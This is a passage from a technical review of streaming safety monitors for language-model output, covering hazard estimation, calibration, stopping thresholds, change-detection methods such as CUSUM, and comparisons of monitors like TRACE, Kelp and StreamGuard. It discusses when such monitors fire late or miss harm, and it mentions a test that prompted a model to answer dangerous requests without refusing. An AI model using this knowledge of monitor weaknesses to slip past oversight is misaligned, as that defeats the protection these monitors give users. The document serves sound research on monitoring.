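With 100 onsets in about 147,500 rows, a model that always predicted no onset would be right 99.93 percent of the time. Developers often respond by giving the rare class more weight in the loss. This can help a network learn, but it also changes what the output means. If each onset counts w times, a hazard of h becomes

w × h / (1 − h + w × h)

With a weight of 10, a true per-token hazard of 0.1 percent produces an estimate of 0.99 percent. This error compounds across tokens. Over 300 tokens, the true risk is 26 percent, but the weighted model's estimate is 95 percent.

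Subtracting log w from every log-odds score undoes the distortion, at least if the model is flexible enough to fit the data well. Keeping every onset but only one in ten of the other rows has the same effect as a weight of 10 and needs the same correction. Dropping rows saves computation, but it doesn't work for responses with unknown onsets because their cumulative risk depends on every token.

Weighting whole responses distorts the cumulative risk instead. In the training data that Garg and colleagues drew from WildGuard, a third of the responses are harmful. They give each of these a weight of 2, so the loss treats harmful and safe responses as equally common. If the hidden states carried no information about a response, training would push its cumulative risk toward 50 percent. That is about three times the actual rate in the test set for Qwen3-8B, where 16 percent of responses are harmful.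 A cumulative risk of 50 percent from a model trained this way therefore doesn't mean an even chance of harm.

Training also depends on the network's initial scores. If they were all zero, the network would output a hazard of 0.5 at every token, and the cumulative risk would reach 99.9 percent after ten tokens. The network would then learn almost nothing from harmful responses, since R is already close to 1, while long safe responses would have very large losses. Garg and colleagues avoid this by choosing an initial score that makes the cumulative risk at the average response length match the share of harmful responses. For 300 tokens and a 10 percent share, that score is about −7.95, which gives a hazard of 0.035 percent per token.

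### Smoothing and calibration

Token scores tend to fluctuate, so monitors often smooth them. *AERIC* uses an exponential moving average that combines 30 percent of the current score with 70 percent of the previous average. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average is 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66 on the first three tokens that score 1.

Smoothing is reasonable for a general warning score, but it can distort a true hazard, which should sometimes spike. Suppose a response has a 50 percent hazard at one token and no risk anywhere else. The same moving average would turn this spike into a series of hazards of 0.15, 0.105, 0.074 and so on. The cumulative risk would eventually reach only 41 percent, most of it after the dangerous token. It is better to smooth inside the model, for example with a recurrent state, and let the likelihood determine how quickly the hazard changes.

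The simplest calibration check is to add up the predicted hazards over all at-risk tokens in new data and compare the total with the number of onsets. The two should be close. If the predicted total is 100, chance alone would produce about 80 to 120 onsets, so errors smaller than about 20% would be hard to detect. The totals should also match separately for early and late tokens, for different kinds of request and for each language model, but each group contains fewer onsets, which makes the test less precise.

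If new data contain half as many onsets as predicted, subtracting log 2 from every score roughly halves the small hazards and corrects the predicted total. Shifting every score by the same amount can't fix a hazard curve with the wrong shape, so a model trained on one HaloGuard corpus and applied to the other would need separate corrections for the first token and for the rest.

A model can rank cases very well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. Kvamme and Borgan cite an earlier finding that this was true of DeepHit, a neural survival model whose loss includes a term for ranking cases correctly. When harm is rare, a poor model can also have a low average squared error. If 0.05 percent of responses turn harmful, predicting that none will gives an error of just 0.0005. Log-likelihood is better for detecting this problem because it heavily penalizes a model that gives near-zero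 risk to a response that turns harmful.

### Hazards from the model's own probabilities

In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues used a language model's next-token probabilities to estimate hazards without human labels. Their event was a change in the final answer rather than harm. At each token of one GPT-3.5 response, they substituted each alternative to which the model gave at least a 5 percent chance and sampled 30 continuations. A second language model extracted the final answers. If an alternative led to a very different distribution of answers, they added its probability to the hazard at that token. For example, two such alternatives with probabilities of 10 and 15 percent would give a hazard of 25 percent.

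Their paper gives the survival function as S(t) = 1 − h(1) × h(2) × … × h(t), which is wrong. The standard formula multiplies the values of 1 − h. With hazards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the two formulas give these results:

| Token | Hazard | Printed formula | Standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.994 | 0.504 |

The printed formula makes survival rise from the second token on, although the chance of having avoided an event can never increase. A single token with zero hazard would also set survival to 1 for the rest of the response. In the paper's graphs, survival falls, and its average at the end of a response ranges from 0.13 to 0.33 across seven tasks. These results fit the standard formula, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in the calculations.

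The low survival figures suggest that most responses passed at least one point where a different token would probably have changed the outcome, but they may overstate how often this happens. Bigelow and colleagues weight each sampled continuation by its probability, even though likely continuations already appear more often in the sample. One short, likely continuation could therefore outweigh the other 29 and make two alternatives look more different than they are. On a simple coin-flip task, average survival was 0.20, even though a separate test found no abrupt changes in the likely answer along any of the responses.

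The same idea can be used to forecast harm. For each likely next token, a judge model decides whether adding it would make the response harmful for the first time, and the hazard is the total probability of the tokens that would. This method needs no onset labels for training, but its accuracy depends on the judge. The 5 percent cutoff on token probability would have to be much lower, because a hazard of 1 in 2,000 could come entirely from unlikely tokens.

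Checking only the next token takes much less compute than the full method, which used about a million tokens per response, so Bigelow and colleagues analyzed just 30 examples per task. The full method is too slow for live monitoring, but developers could use it to compute reference hazards for a small set of prefixes, then use those to test a faster model that estimates hazards from hidden states.

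## When should a hazard estimate stop the response?

A hazard model produces an estimate at every token, but a monitor also needs a rule for deciding when to stop the response. The rule must specify which risk to compare with a threshold and how high to set the threshold. Both choices depend on how bad a wrong stop would be, how bad exposure to the harmful content would be, and whether the monitor will get another chance to act.

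### Four risks at the same token

For a response that is still harmless after token t, a monitor could threshold any of four quantities:

- the hazard at the next token
- the risk that harm begins within the next H tokens
- the risk that harm begins by the end of the response
- the cumulative risk so far, 1 − (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Published monitors use different measures of risk. *AERIC* bases its score on the risk within a short horizon, Kavumba and colleagues estimate something close to the risk by the end of the response, and Garg and colleagues use the cumulative risk so far.

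The two risks that look ahead are cumulative incidences counted from the current token. If e(s) is the hazard of a safe ending at token s, the chance that the response reaches token s while still harmless is

A(s) = product of (1 − h(u) − e(u)) over tokens u from t + 1 to s − 1

and the risk within the next H tokens is the sum of A(s) × h(s) over tokens t + 1 to t + H. Extending the sum to the token cap gives the risk by the end. If both hazards are constant, the sum simplifies to

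risk within H tokens = h / (h + e) × (1 − (1 − h − e)^H)

Without a cap, the risk by the end of the response is h / (h + e), as in Bouke's formula. In this hypothetical example, prefix A is 300 tokens long and its response is probably close to finishing, while prefix B is the first 20 tokens of a long story.

| | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of harm per token | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Hazard of a safe ending per token | 1.8% | 0.1% |
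| Risk within the next 20 tokens | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Risk by the end | 10% | 50% |
| Cumulative risk so far | 45% | 2% |

Prefix A is more likely to turn harmful in the next 20 tokens, but prefix B is five times as likely to turn harmful eventually. A service that can check again in 20 tokens therefore has more reason to act on A now, but B is the greater concern if the service must decide at once whether to release the whole response.

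To use the formula, a model has to forecast future hazards from the current prefix. In *From Detection To Anticipation*, Kumar, Daliri and Gupta (2026) forecast hazards for stuttering. Every 100 milliseconds, their model predicts 15 hazards covering the next 1.5 seconds of speech, which give the risk for any horizon in that range. They also trained a second model to predict the risk for each horizon separately. On 68.9 percent of the moments tested, the second model gave a longer horizon a lower risk than a shorter one, which is impossible for a true risk. Hazards can't produce this error because adding an interval can't lower the total risk. Predicting hazards made the forecasts more consistent but not more accurate, since the two models ranked moments about equally well.

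### Why long responses cross a fixed threshold

Garg and colleagues flag a response when its cumulative risk crosses 0.5. That risk can never fall, so even a small hazard eventually reaches the threshold. With a constant hazard of 0.0005 per token, the crossing comes at

n = log(0.5) / log(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 1,386 tokens

A hazard of 0.0005 is about the average in the first block of the life table, so the rule would cut off a harmless response just for being long.

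A risk of 50 percent would be the right estimate only if nobody had read the text. If the first 1,386 tokens are plainly harmless, the risks at those tokens have passed and don't make harm at the next token any more likely.

Garg and colleagues divided safe responses into five groups by length. On S-Eval, one of their two benchmarks, most false alarms came from the longest group. The same was true of Kelp, which uses the highest token score so far, so accumulating scores isn't the only cause. But accumulation makes the problem worse, because a cumulative score also drifts upward.

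### Calibration, length and resetting

The simplest remedy is to set the threshold using complete safe responses. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, run the monitor on held-out responses and count a safe response as flagged if its score crosses the threshold at any point. They choose the most sensitive threshold for which

(safe responses flagged + 1) / (safe responses + 1) ≤ ε

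With 999 held-out safe responses and a false-alarm limit of 5 percent, the threshold may flag up to 49 of them. The expected false-alarm rate for a whole response is then at most 5 percent if new responses resemble the held-out ones.

Schirmer and colleagues tested this on FineHarm, using scores from the Streaming Content Monitor by Li and colleagues. The calibrated threshold caught nearly all harmful responses and kept false alarms within the limit. It also raised alarms earlier than a more complicated sequential test, although the study measured time from the start of the response, not from the onset of harm. Calibration can't make up for a weak score. With scores from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, on conversations with human attackers, no method caught more than 80 percent of harmful responses.

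A limit on the overall false alarm rate also doesn't spread false alarms evenly across responses of different lengths. At a 5 percent rate, the monitor could be stopping 25 percent of the longest fifth of safe responses and none of the others. A threshold that rises with token position can correct this. One version adds up the hazards so far and subtracts the total that safe text typically accumulates by that position. If the typical hazard is 0.0005 per token, the harmless 1,386-token response has an excess of zero. Schirmer and colleagues leave thresholds that vary by position to future work.

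Subtracting a baseline can delay an alarm. If the hazard is only 0.0001 for 1,000 tokens, the excess falls to −0.4, and a harmful passage must make up that deficit before it can trigger an alarm. Resetting the excess to zero whenever it becomes negative prevents this delay. A monitor can also add up hazards over only the last 100 tokens, or reset its total when a more accurate check finds the text harmless.

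### A threshold based on costs

Let p be the chance that a response will turn harmful if it continues. Write W for the cost of stopping a response that would have stayed harmless and E for the cost of exposing the user to harm. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and continuing has an expected cost of p × E. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > W / E

A threshold of 0.5 on p makes sense only if exposing a user to harmful content and wrongly stopping a response are equally bad. If exposure is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.01 percent. A service should therefore use a much lower threshold for weapons instructions than for insults.

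This rule needs calibrated probabilities, while a limit on false alarms needs only scores that rank responses well. But setting that limit still requires judging how bad exposure to harmful content is compared with a wrong stop. Suppose 5 in 10,000 responses turn harmful and the monitor stops 5 percent of the safe ones. Per 10,000 responses, it then stops about 500 harmless ones to catch at most five harmful ones, which is worthwhile only if exposure is at least 100 times as bad as a wrong stop.

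### The value of waiting

The expected-loss rule compares stopping now with never stopping, but a streaming monitor can also wait and stop at a later token. Suppose 1,000 responses have similar prefixes and 100 of them will eventually turn harmful. A wrong stop has a loss of 1, and an exposure has a loss of 20. If the monitor waits 20 tokens, 10 responses turn harmful during the wait. It can then identify 81 of the other 90 that will turn harmful, while wrongly flagging 90 of the 900 harmless ones.

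| Policy | Wrong stops | Exposures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all responses now | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Never stop | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wait 20 tokens, then stop the flagged ones | 90 | 19 | 470 |

The risk by the end of the response is 10 percent, well above the 4.8 percent threshold, yet waiting leads to about half the loss of stopping at once. If 50 of the 100 harmful responses turned harmful during the 20-token wait, those exposures alone would produce a loss of 1,000, and stopping immediately would be better. Whether to wait therefore depends on the risk during the wait and on how much the extra text will reveal.

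### Milder actions

Holding tokens back makes it safer to wait before stopping the response, because the user doesn't see harm that begins in the held text. *SentGuard* describes a buffer that releases each sentence only after a check, while the language model writes the next one. In the example, holding back the 20 tokens would prevent the ten early exposures and reduce the total cost from 470 to 270, if the monitor recognizes the harm in the held text. The user would wait slightly longer for the response to start.

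A monitor can also call a slower, more accurate check. Suppose the check adds a loss of 0.05 on the same scale, misses 10 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. If the only options are to continue, check or stop, checking has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.8 and 29 percent. Below that range, the monitor should let the response continue, and above it, the monitor should stop the response without checking.

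The clearest measurements come from streamed video. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a lightweight monitor to decide when to call a video-language model to examine the latest frames of each 81-frame video.

| System | Harmful frames shown per unsafe video | Harmless videos interrupted | Frames checked per harmless video |
|---|---|---|---|
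| No monitor | 46.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Cheap monitor stops the video | 6.61 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Cheap monitor calls the video model | 2.35 | 0.4% | 5.3 |
| Video model checks everything | 0.91 | 1.8% | 80.1 |

When Cao and colleagues did the same amount of checking on random parts of the videos, viewers saw 37.20 harmful frames. Most of the benefit therefore came from the lightweight monitor's choice of what to check. The results probably overstate the video model's performance somewhat, because that model also helped define which frames counted as harmful.

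Anthropic's two-stage classifier uses the same approach for text. *PGuard* (2026) describes another such system, which sends only flagged content to a reasoning model and lets the service choose whether to report the content, interrupt the response or steer it.

Steering changes what the model writes next without ending the response. In one test by Garg and colleagues, the system edited the model's internal activations in 1,081 of 1,441 safe responses, yet refusals rose only from 24.8 to 25.4 percent. Stopping three-quarters of safe responses would be unacceptable, so a gentler action such as steering can have a much lower threshold than stopping. However, the refusal rate doesn't show whether the edited answers became less useful.

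### Quickest change detection

Quickest change detection, which began with quality control in factories, deals with the tradeoff between delay and false alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews the theory. Observations follow one distribution until an unknown change point and another afterward, and the aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it. For a response, the change point is the onset of harmful content, and the observations are the monitor's measurements at each token.

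In the 1960s, Albert Shiryaev derived the best rule for a change point with a known prior distribution. The rule tracks the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Write L for the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the latest observation is in harmful text than in harmless text. In terms of odds, the update is

new odds = L × (old odds + h) / (1 − h)

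Here the hazard h is the prior for the change point. Shiryaev assumed a constant hazard, but the same update works when the hazard varies by token. At each token, the hazard slightly raises the odds that harmful content has begun, then the evidence scales those odds up or down.

If the evidence is uninformative, L is always 1 and the formula gives the cumulative risk so far. Only informative evidence can lower the probability. Suppose the hazard is 0.0005 and each harmless token has a likelihood ratio of 0.9. The probability then settles at about 0.45 percent, however long the response becomes.

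If harm begins and each harmful token has a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability that harm has begun passes 90 percent after seven tokens. It would take five if the hazard model had forecast a 5 percent hazard at the first harmful token. With weaker evidence, a ratio of 1.2, the same forecast would reduce the delay from 39 tokens to 28. A good hazard forecast therefore helps most when the text gives only weak signs of harm.

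If the model is correct, a 90 percent threshold means that at most 10 percent of alarms come before harm has begun. Calibration on safe responses instead limits the share of safe responses that the monitor stops. When harm is rare, as in the example with 500 wrong stops, nearly all alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, needs no hazard. It updates a running total W by

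new W = max(0, old W + log L)

and raises an alarm when W exceeds log γ, which guarantees an average of at least γ tokens between false alarms on harmless text. The reset to zero prevents a long harmless passage from building up credit. With γ = 1,000 and a likelihood ratio of 3, CUSUM also takes seven tokens.

Halme and Koivunen compared the methods in a simulation, tuning each to average 1,000 steps between false alarms. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but Shiryaev's rule was faster when the change came later. Every method was slowest when the change came at the start. This is a serious weakness for text, because harm may begin at the first token. Shiryaev's rule can reduce this delay by starting from a risk estimated from the request, whereas standard CUSUM always starts from zero.

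The classical penalties don't fully fit a monitor meant to prevent harm. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) gives Shiryaev's penalties as 1 for an alarm before the change and a fixed amount for each observation after it. Stopping one token before harm begins therefore counts as a full false alarm, even though it would be ideal for a user. Halme and Koivunen describe an alternative that penalizes an alarm less if it is close to the change. Even this alternative doesn't distinguish a response that was about to turn harmful from one that would have ended safely.

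### Change detection on language-model output

The most detailed application to tokens concerns hallucinations rather than harmful content. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tested detectors on 2,700 responses, 943 of which contained a hallucination. After an accurate token, the next token began a hallucination about 0.4 percent of the time. This rate is close to an onset hazard, but it also counts hallucinations after the first in the same response.

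When false alarms are an average of 100 accurate tokens apart, the shortest delay theoretically possible is about 1.3 tokens, but the detectors were much slower.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees on each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
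| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

CUSUM had the shortest delay but caught the fewest onsets, so it may have been faster partly because it caught only the easier ones. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the response, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes about two-thirds of the improvement over logistic regression to a better score for each token and about a quarter to CUSUM's accumulation of evidence.

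The false-alarm rate of one per 100 tokens is also too high for stopping responses. The average response had about 120 tokens, so this rate would cut off roughly 70 percent of accurate responses if the alarms were independent. Itkin notes that limiting false alarms to 1 percent of responses would require a rate near 1 in 10,000 tokens.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to conversation turns. If the total is high but still below the alarm threshold, the system simulates how the conversation might continue before deciding. With CUSUM, it wrongly flagged 7.9 percent of harmless conversations, compared with 13.8 percent without it, but its warnings came later, an average of 1.11 rather than 1.49 turns before the model complied with a harmful request. Raising the threshold without CUSUM might also have reduced false alarms and delayed warnings, so these results don't show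 that CUSUM is better.

Cao and colleagues found that thresholding the latest score worked better than CUSUM for both video lengths they tested. CUSUM's guarantees assume independent observations with known distributions, and neither condition holds for scores that a neural network computes from overlapping text or video. In Itkin's data, the correlation between neighboring scores was 0.94. If each score already reflects the whole prefix, adding up the scores token by token counts the same evidence repeatedly.

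CUSUM can still help locate a change after an alarm. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies it to the tokens of a user's prompt and takes the last reset to zero as the estimated start of an adversarial passage. The last reset in a response could similarly show how much text to withdraw.

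## Do hazard-based monitors intervene at better times than per-token classifiers?

Nobody appears to have trained a hazard model and a per-token classifier on the same activations and onset labels, then compared them at the same false-alarm rate. Existing tests of language-model monitors change several variables at once, and most can't show whether an alarm was well timed because they lack onset labels or safe responses. Controlled comparisons in intensive care and nuclear fusion come closer to isolating the effect of using a hazard model, but their results conflict on whether it helps.

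| Monitor | What its score estimates | Onsets marked in the timing test | False-alarm rates matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, by Garg and colleagues | Cumulative risk, from token hazards | No | In one of two analyses |
| *AERIC* | Harm beginning within 16 tokens, plus two other scores | No | No |
| StreamGuard, by Kavumba and colleagues | Harmfulness of likely continuations | First unsafe sentence | No |
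| *NExT-Guard* | Signs of danger at the current token | First unsafe token | No |

### Accumulated hazards against the highest token score

TRACE is the most direct test of token hazards so far. It reads the language model's activations at one layer and matches each token to the nearest of 800 learned activation patterns, which Garg and colleagues call concepts. A small recurrent network combines the activation with the concept and outputs a hazard. TRACE flags a response when the cumulative risk reaches 0.5.

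Its main baseline in the test was Kelp, the per-token classifier with a recurrent risk state. Kelp read the same layer and flagged a response when any token's score reached 0.5. Three models of about 8 billion parameters each generated the responses to prompts from the safety datasets WildGuard and S-Eval.

| Model and prompts | F1, TRACE | F1, Kelp | Safe responses flagged, TRACE | Safe responses flagged, Kelp |
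|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, WildGuard | 83.7 | 80.3 | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen, S-Eval | 93.5 | 89.6 | 7.9% | 10.9% |
| Llama, WildGuard | 78.9 | 69.3 | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| Llama, S-Eval | 96.1 | 91.9 | 2.7% | 12.2% |
| InternLM, WildGuard | 73.4 | 73.5 | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| InternLM, S-Eval | 91.8 | 90.4 | 4.2% | 7.8% |

TRACE had the higher F1 in five of the six settings, and the sixth was nearly a tie. Part of this lead comes from where the threshold of 0.5 falls on each monitor's scale. For Qwen's answers to the WildGuard prompts, TRACE caught 251 of 284 harmful responses with 65 false alarms. Kelp's published figures imply that it caught about 263, with about 108 false alarms. The two monitors ranked these responses almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.976 for TRACE and 0.975 for Kelp. A higher threshold for Kelp would probably have reduced the difference in F1. The Llama results are harder to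 explain this way, because TRACE also ranked those responses better.

Garg and colleagues compared timing more fairly by giving each monitor the most sensitive threshold that flagged at most 5 percent of safe validation responses. TRACE caught more harmful responses in all six settings, and its median first alarm came earlier than Kelp's in four settings and later in two. The largest timing gap was on InternLM's WildGuard responses, where the monitors caught almost the same share of harmful responses but Kelp's median alarm came 3.7 percent of the way through and TRACE's at 27.9 percent. With both thresholds at 0.5, the medians in that setting were 10.8 percent for Kelp and 17.0 percent for TRACE.

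We can't tell which of these alarms came at the better time, because the responses have no onset labels. In a 400-token response, Kelp's alarm at 3.7 percent would come at token 15, and TRACE's at 27.9 percent would come at token 112. If harm began at token 100, TRACE would let 12 harmful tokens through, while Kelp would cut off 85 harmless ones. If harm began at token 5, both alarms would be late, Kelp's by 10 tokens and TRACE's by 107.

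Accumulation may explain some of TRACE's late alarms. Kelp can fire on a single suspicious token, but TRACE needs a cumulative risk of 0.5, which requires either one very large hazard or a run of smaller ones, such as 14 tokens at 5 percent each. Accumulation can't be the whole explanation, since TRACE was the earlier monitor in most settings.

The ablations, in which Garg and colleagues removed or changed one part of TRACE at a time, also don't show whether a different output would have done as well as the hazard, because every version kept the hazard output. On Qwen's WildGuard responses, TRACE had an F1 of 84.4 with activations alone, 79.5 with concepts alone and 83.7 with both. The concepts make the system's decisions easier to inspect but contribute almost nothing to detection.

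The missing ablation would take little extra work, because TRACE's recurrent network already has a second output that predicts whether the completed response is harmful. The tests use this output only at the last token, where it had an F1 of 83.5 on Qwen's WildGuard responses, almost the same as the hazard output's 83.7. If the researchers trained it on every prefix and set both outputs' thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate, they could compare a per-token classifier with an otherwise identical hazard model.

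Other differences also favor TRACE. Its developers tuned TRACE's training settings with a 100-trial search on each dataset but trained Kelp on its published schedule. They had to rebuild Kelp because its paper and released code differ on several details, and some of their results don't match the original ones. They also ran Kelp with only one random seed. Over three seeds, TRACE's F1 on Llama's WildGuard responses had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

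TRACE's steering isn't evidence for hazard-based timing either, because it starts editing whenever a token matches a harmful concept, regardless of the cumulative risk. The steering cut the share of harmful answers from 87.3 to 30.6 percent on WildGuard prompts that had originally drawn a harmful response from Qwen.

### A forecast for the next 16 tokens

*AERIC* describes a monitor that combines three scores. The forecasting score is trained on responses from FineHarm, with onset labels that mark a token 1 if harm begins within the next 16 tokens. The support score separates safe or calming text from text that is harmful or about to become so. The residual score is trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, and should be higher for the unsafe one. The monitor adds the forecasting and residual scores, subtracts the support score and smooths the result.

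The main tests used two datasets in which the harm is often implicit, as when a polite reply gives dangerous medical advice. The figures are AUC, and the monitor takes Qwen3-8B's activations as input.

| Scores used | DiaSafety (1,094 responses) | Harmful Advice (550 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Forecast and support | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| All three | 0.714 | 0.858 |
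| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, for comparison | 0.683 | 0.822 |

The forecast alone only matched the per-token classifier on DiaSafety and did much worse on Harmful Advice. Most of the improvement on Harmful Advice came from the support score. Its training data include text that is already harmful, so it is close to an ordinary per-token classifier with its sign reversed. The researchers didn't test the support score by itself, so the forecast may add little to it. The full monitor's lead over Qwen3Guard is also uncertain, because their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap on both datasets.

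However, this test also puts the forecast at a disadvantage, because it uses the monitor's score at the end of the response, where the smoothing gives 97 percent of the weight to the last ten tokens. By then any harm has usually begun, so a score for harm that is about to begin should be low. The paper's formula even sets the label back to 0 after the onset, as if the text were harmless again, whereas a hazard model would drop those tokens. The low AUC is therefore weak evidence of how well the score forecasts harm before it begins.

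A second test measured how soon the alarms came. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 320 dangerous requests from the HarmBench benchmark and instructed it to answer directly, without refusals or disclaimers.

| Monitor | Alarm within 8 tokens | Within 16 | Within 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AERIC* | 57.5% | 58.8% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 4.7% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

About 89 percent of the first monitor's alarms came within eight tokens, which is barely enough text for "Sure, here is how you can do that." An alarm that early probably reflects the request and the model's willingness to answer it more than harmful content in the response. The monitor also receives a summary of the prompt's activations. Since every prompt was dangerous, a monitor that read only the prompt and fired at the first token could have scored 100 percent. The evaluation had no safe responses to similar requests and no record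 of which responses turned harmful, so the number of correct alarms is unknown.

The comparison is more lopsided because the researchers tuned their own monitor's threshold but ran Qwen3Guard at its built-in setting. They chose the threshold that triggered the most alarms within 16 tokens while flagging at most 10 percent of safe calibration responses. Lowering that limit to 5 percent reduced the share of harmful calibration responses caught within 16 tokens from 89.8 to 76.6 percent. Kavumba and colleagues found that the same version of Qwen3Guard flags only about 5 percent of safe responses that resemble harmful ones, so it probably ran at a lower false-alarm rate than the researchers' monitor.

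The researchers also counted the answer tokens each monitor withheld. Their monitor withheld an average of 32.5 per prompt, and Qwen3Guard withheld 4.3. This measure gives the best score to an alarm at the first token, even if the next 50 tokens would have been harmless.

The monitor has a clearer advantage in speed. It increased response time by 2.3 percent, compared with 79.4 percent for Qwen3Guard, because it reuses the language model's own activations. A per-token classifier built on the same activations would be just as fast, so this advantage doesn't depend on forecasting.

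### Forecasts from sampled continuations

StreamGuard estimates eventual risk rather than a hazard, but it is still a useful test of whether forecasts lead to earlier stops. Kavumba and colleagues compared it with Qwen3Guard-Stream on the 813 ordinary responses from QwenGuardTest. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the marked unsafe sentence. Both monitors had to flag two tokens in a row.

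The table also includes two variants of StreamGuard. The standard version learns from the average harmfulness of the sampled continuations, while one variant learns from the most harmful continuation and the other from the least harmful. The last column shows the share of safe responses flagged on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless text that resembles harmful text.

| Monitor (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | Safe responses flagged |
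|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average continuation | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, most harmful continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, least harmful continuation | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

StreamGuard stopped 2.7 percentage points more responses on time than Qwen3Guard did, or about 22 of the 813. All of this gain came from missing fewer responses. Among the responses that each monitor caught, 97.4 percent of StreamGuard's stops were on time, compared with 97.6 percent of Qwen3Guard's. The forecasts helped StreamGuard catch more harmful responses, but there is no sign that it caught them sooner.

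The test could hardly have shown such a benefit. It counts any stop before the end of the unsafe sentence as on time, so a monitor that stopped every response at its first token would score 100 percent. Harm begins after the first sentence in only about 73 of the responses. A forecast could help most in those, but Kavumba and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

The nearly equal false-alarm rates are the best evidence that StreamGuard's lead isn't just greater sensitivity, but they come from a different dataset, and the rates aren't as close at every model size. The 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard stopped 92.4 percent of responses on time and flagged 6.0 percent of safe ones, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard stopped 91.0 percent on time and flagged 4.9 percent of safe ones. Among the variants, the on-time and false-alarm rates are strongly linked. Learning from the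 most harmful continuation raised the on-time rate by 2.5 points, almost as much as StreamGuard's whole lead, but flagged about 50 percent more safe responses.

The two monitors also differ in their underlying language models and training data. Kavumba and colleagues could isolate the effect of forecasting by training a second copy of StreamGuard on the same responses, replacing the forecasts with labels for whether harm has begun.

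### Alarms compared with marked onsets

*NExT-Guard* is the only one of the four studies that compares alarms with human labels of the first harmful token. Its monitor does not use a hazard. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, of which only a few are active at once. The researchers kept the features, typically 32, whose activity best separated safe from unsafe examples. At each token, the monitor sums their activity, giving more weight to features that separate the examples better, and stops the response if the total crosses a threshold.

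For the timing test, the researchers chose 300 responses in which the unsafe passage was easy to locate, and annotators marked the tokens with explicitly risky content. The new monitor's alarms had a similar distribution to the marked onsets. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor, both trained on token labels, tended to raise alarms earlier. The researchers attribute this to oversensitivity to individual keywords.

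A monitor's alarms can have the same distribution as the onsets of harm and still come at the wrong time in each response. Suppose harm begins 20 percent of the way through one response and 60 percent of the way through another. A monitor that fires at 60 percent in the first and 20 percent in the second matches the distribution exactly, but its first alarm is far too late and its second far too early. Comparing the monitors' timing requires the gap between alarm and onset in each response, and the paper reports only the distributions.

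The early alarms may also come from a different definition of onset. The Streaming Content Monitor was trained on sentence-based labels, so it should fire before the first explicit detail even when it works as intended. All 300 responses turned harmful, so an early alarm kept the harmful part from the reader. Early alarms would be a fault if the same monitors stopped many similar responses that stayed safe, but the test included no safe responses and didn't set the monitors to the same false-alarm rate.

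### Controlled comparisons outside language models

The closest controlled comparison comes from hospitals. In *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction*, Yèche, Burger and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of model to warn of emergencies in intensive care. One was a classifier that predicted whether an emergency would occur within a fixed horizon of 12 or 24 hours. The other predicted the hazard at each future time step, from which the risk over the same horizon can be calculated. Both used the same type of recurrent network and the same patient data.

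With standard training, the hazard model did worse than the classifier. It scored 21.5 out of 100 on predicting the need for mechanical ventilation, compared with the classifier's 34.3, and failed to train on predicting decompensation (a rapid deterioration). This happened because splitting one yes-or-no question into many small steps makes positive examples extremely rare. Yèche and colleagues fixed the training problem by starting the network's predictions at the average hazard, as TRACE does, and ignoring events beyond the horizon. The hazard model then did about as well as the classifier at individual time steps.

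They also scored the alarms themselves. The scores below, out of 100, combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of events caught, across all thresholds. Smoothed labels change gradually from 0 to 1 instead of suddenly, so the model isn't trained to predict distant events with certainty.

| Model | Circulatory failure | Ventilation | Decompensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 66.0 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
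| Classifier, smoothed labels | 76.4 | 64.7 | 68.4 |
| Hazard model | 75.2 | 64.2 | 70.0 |
| Hazard model, smoothed labels | 77.5 | 64.8 | 70.9 |
| Same, with more weight on imminent risk | 79.5 | 66.7 | 71.3 |

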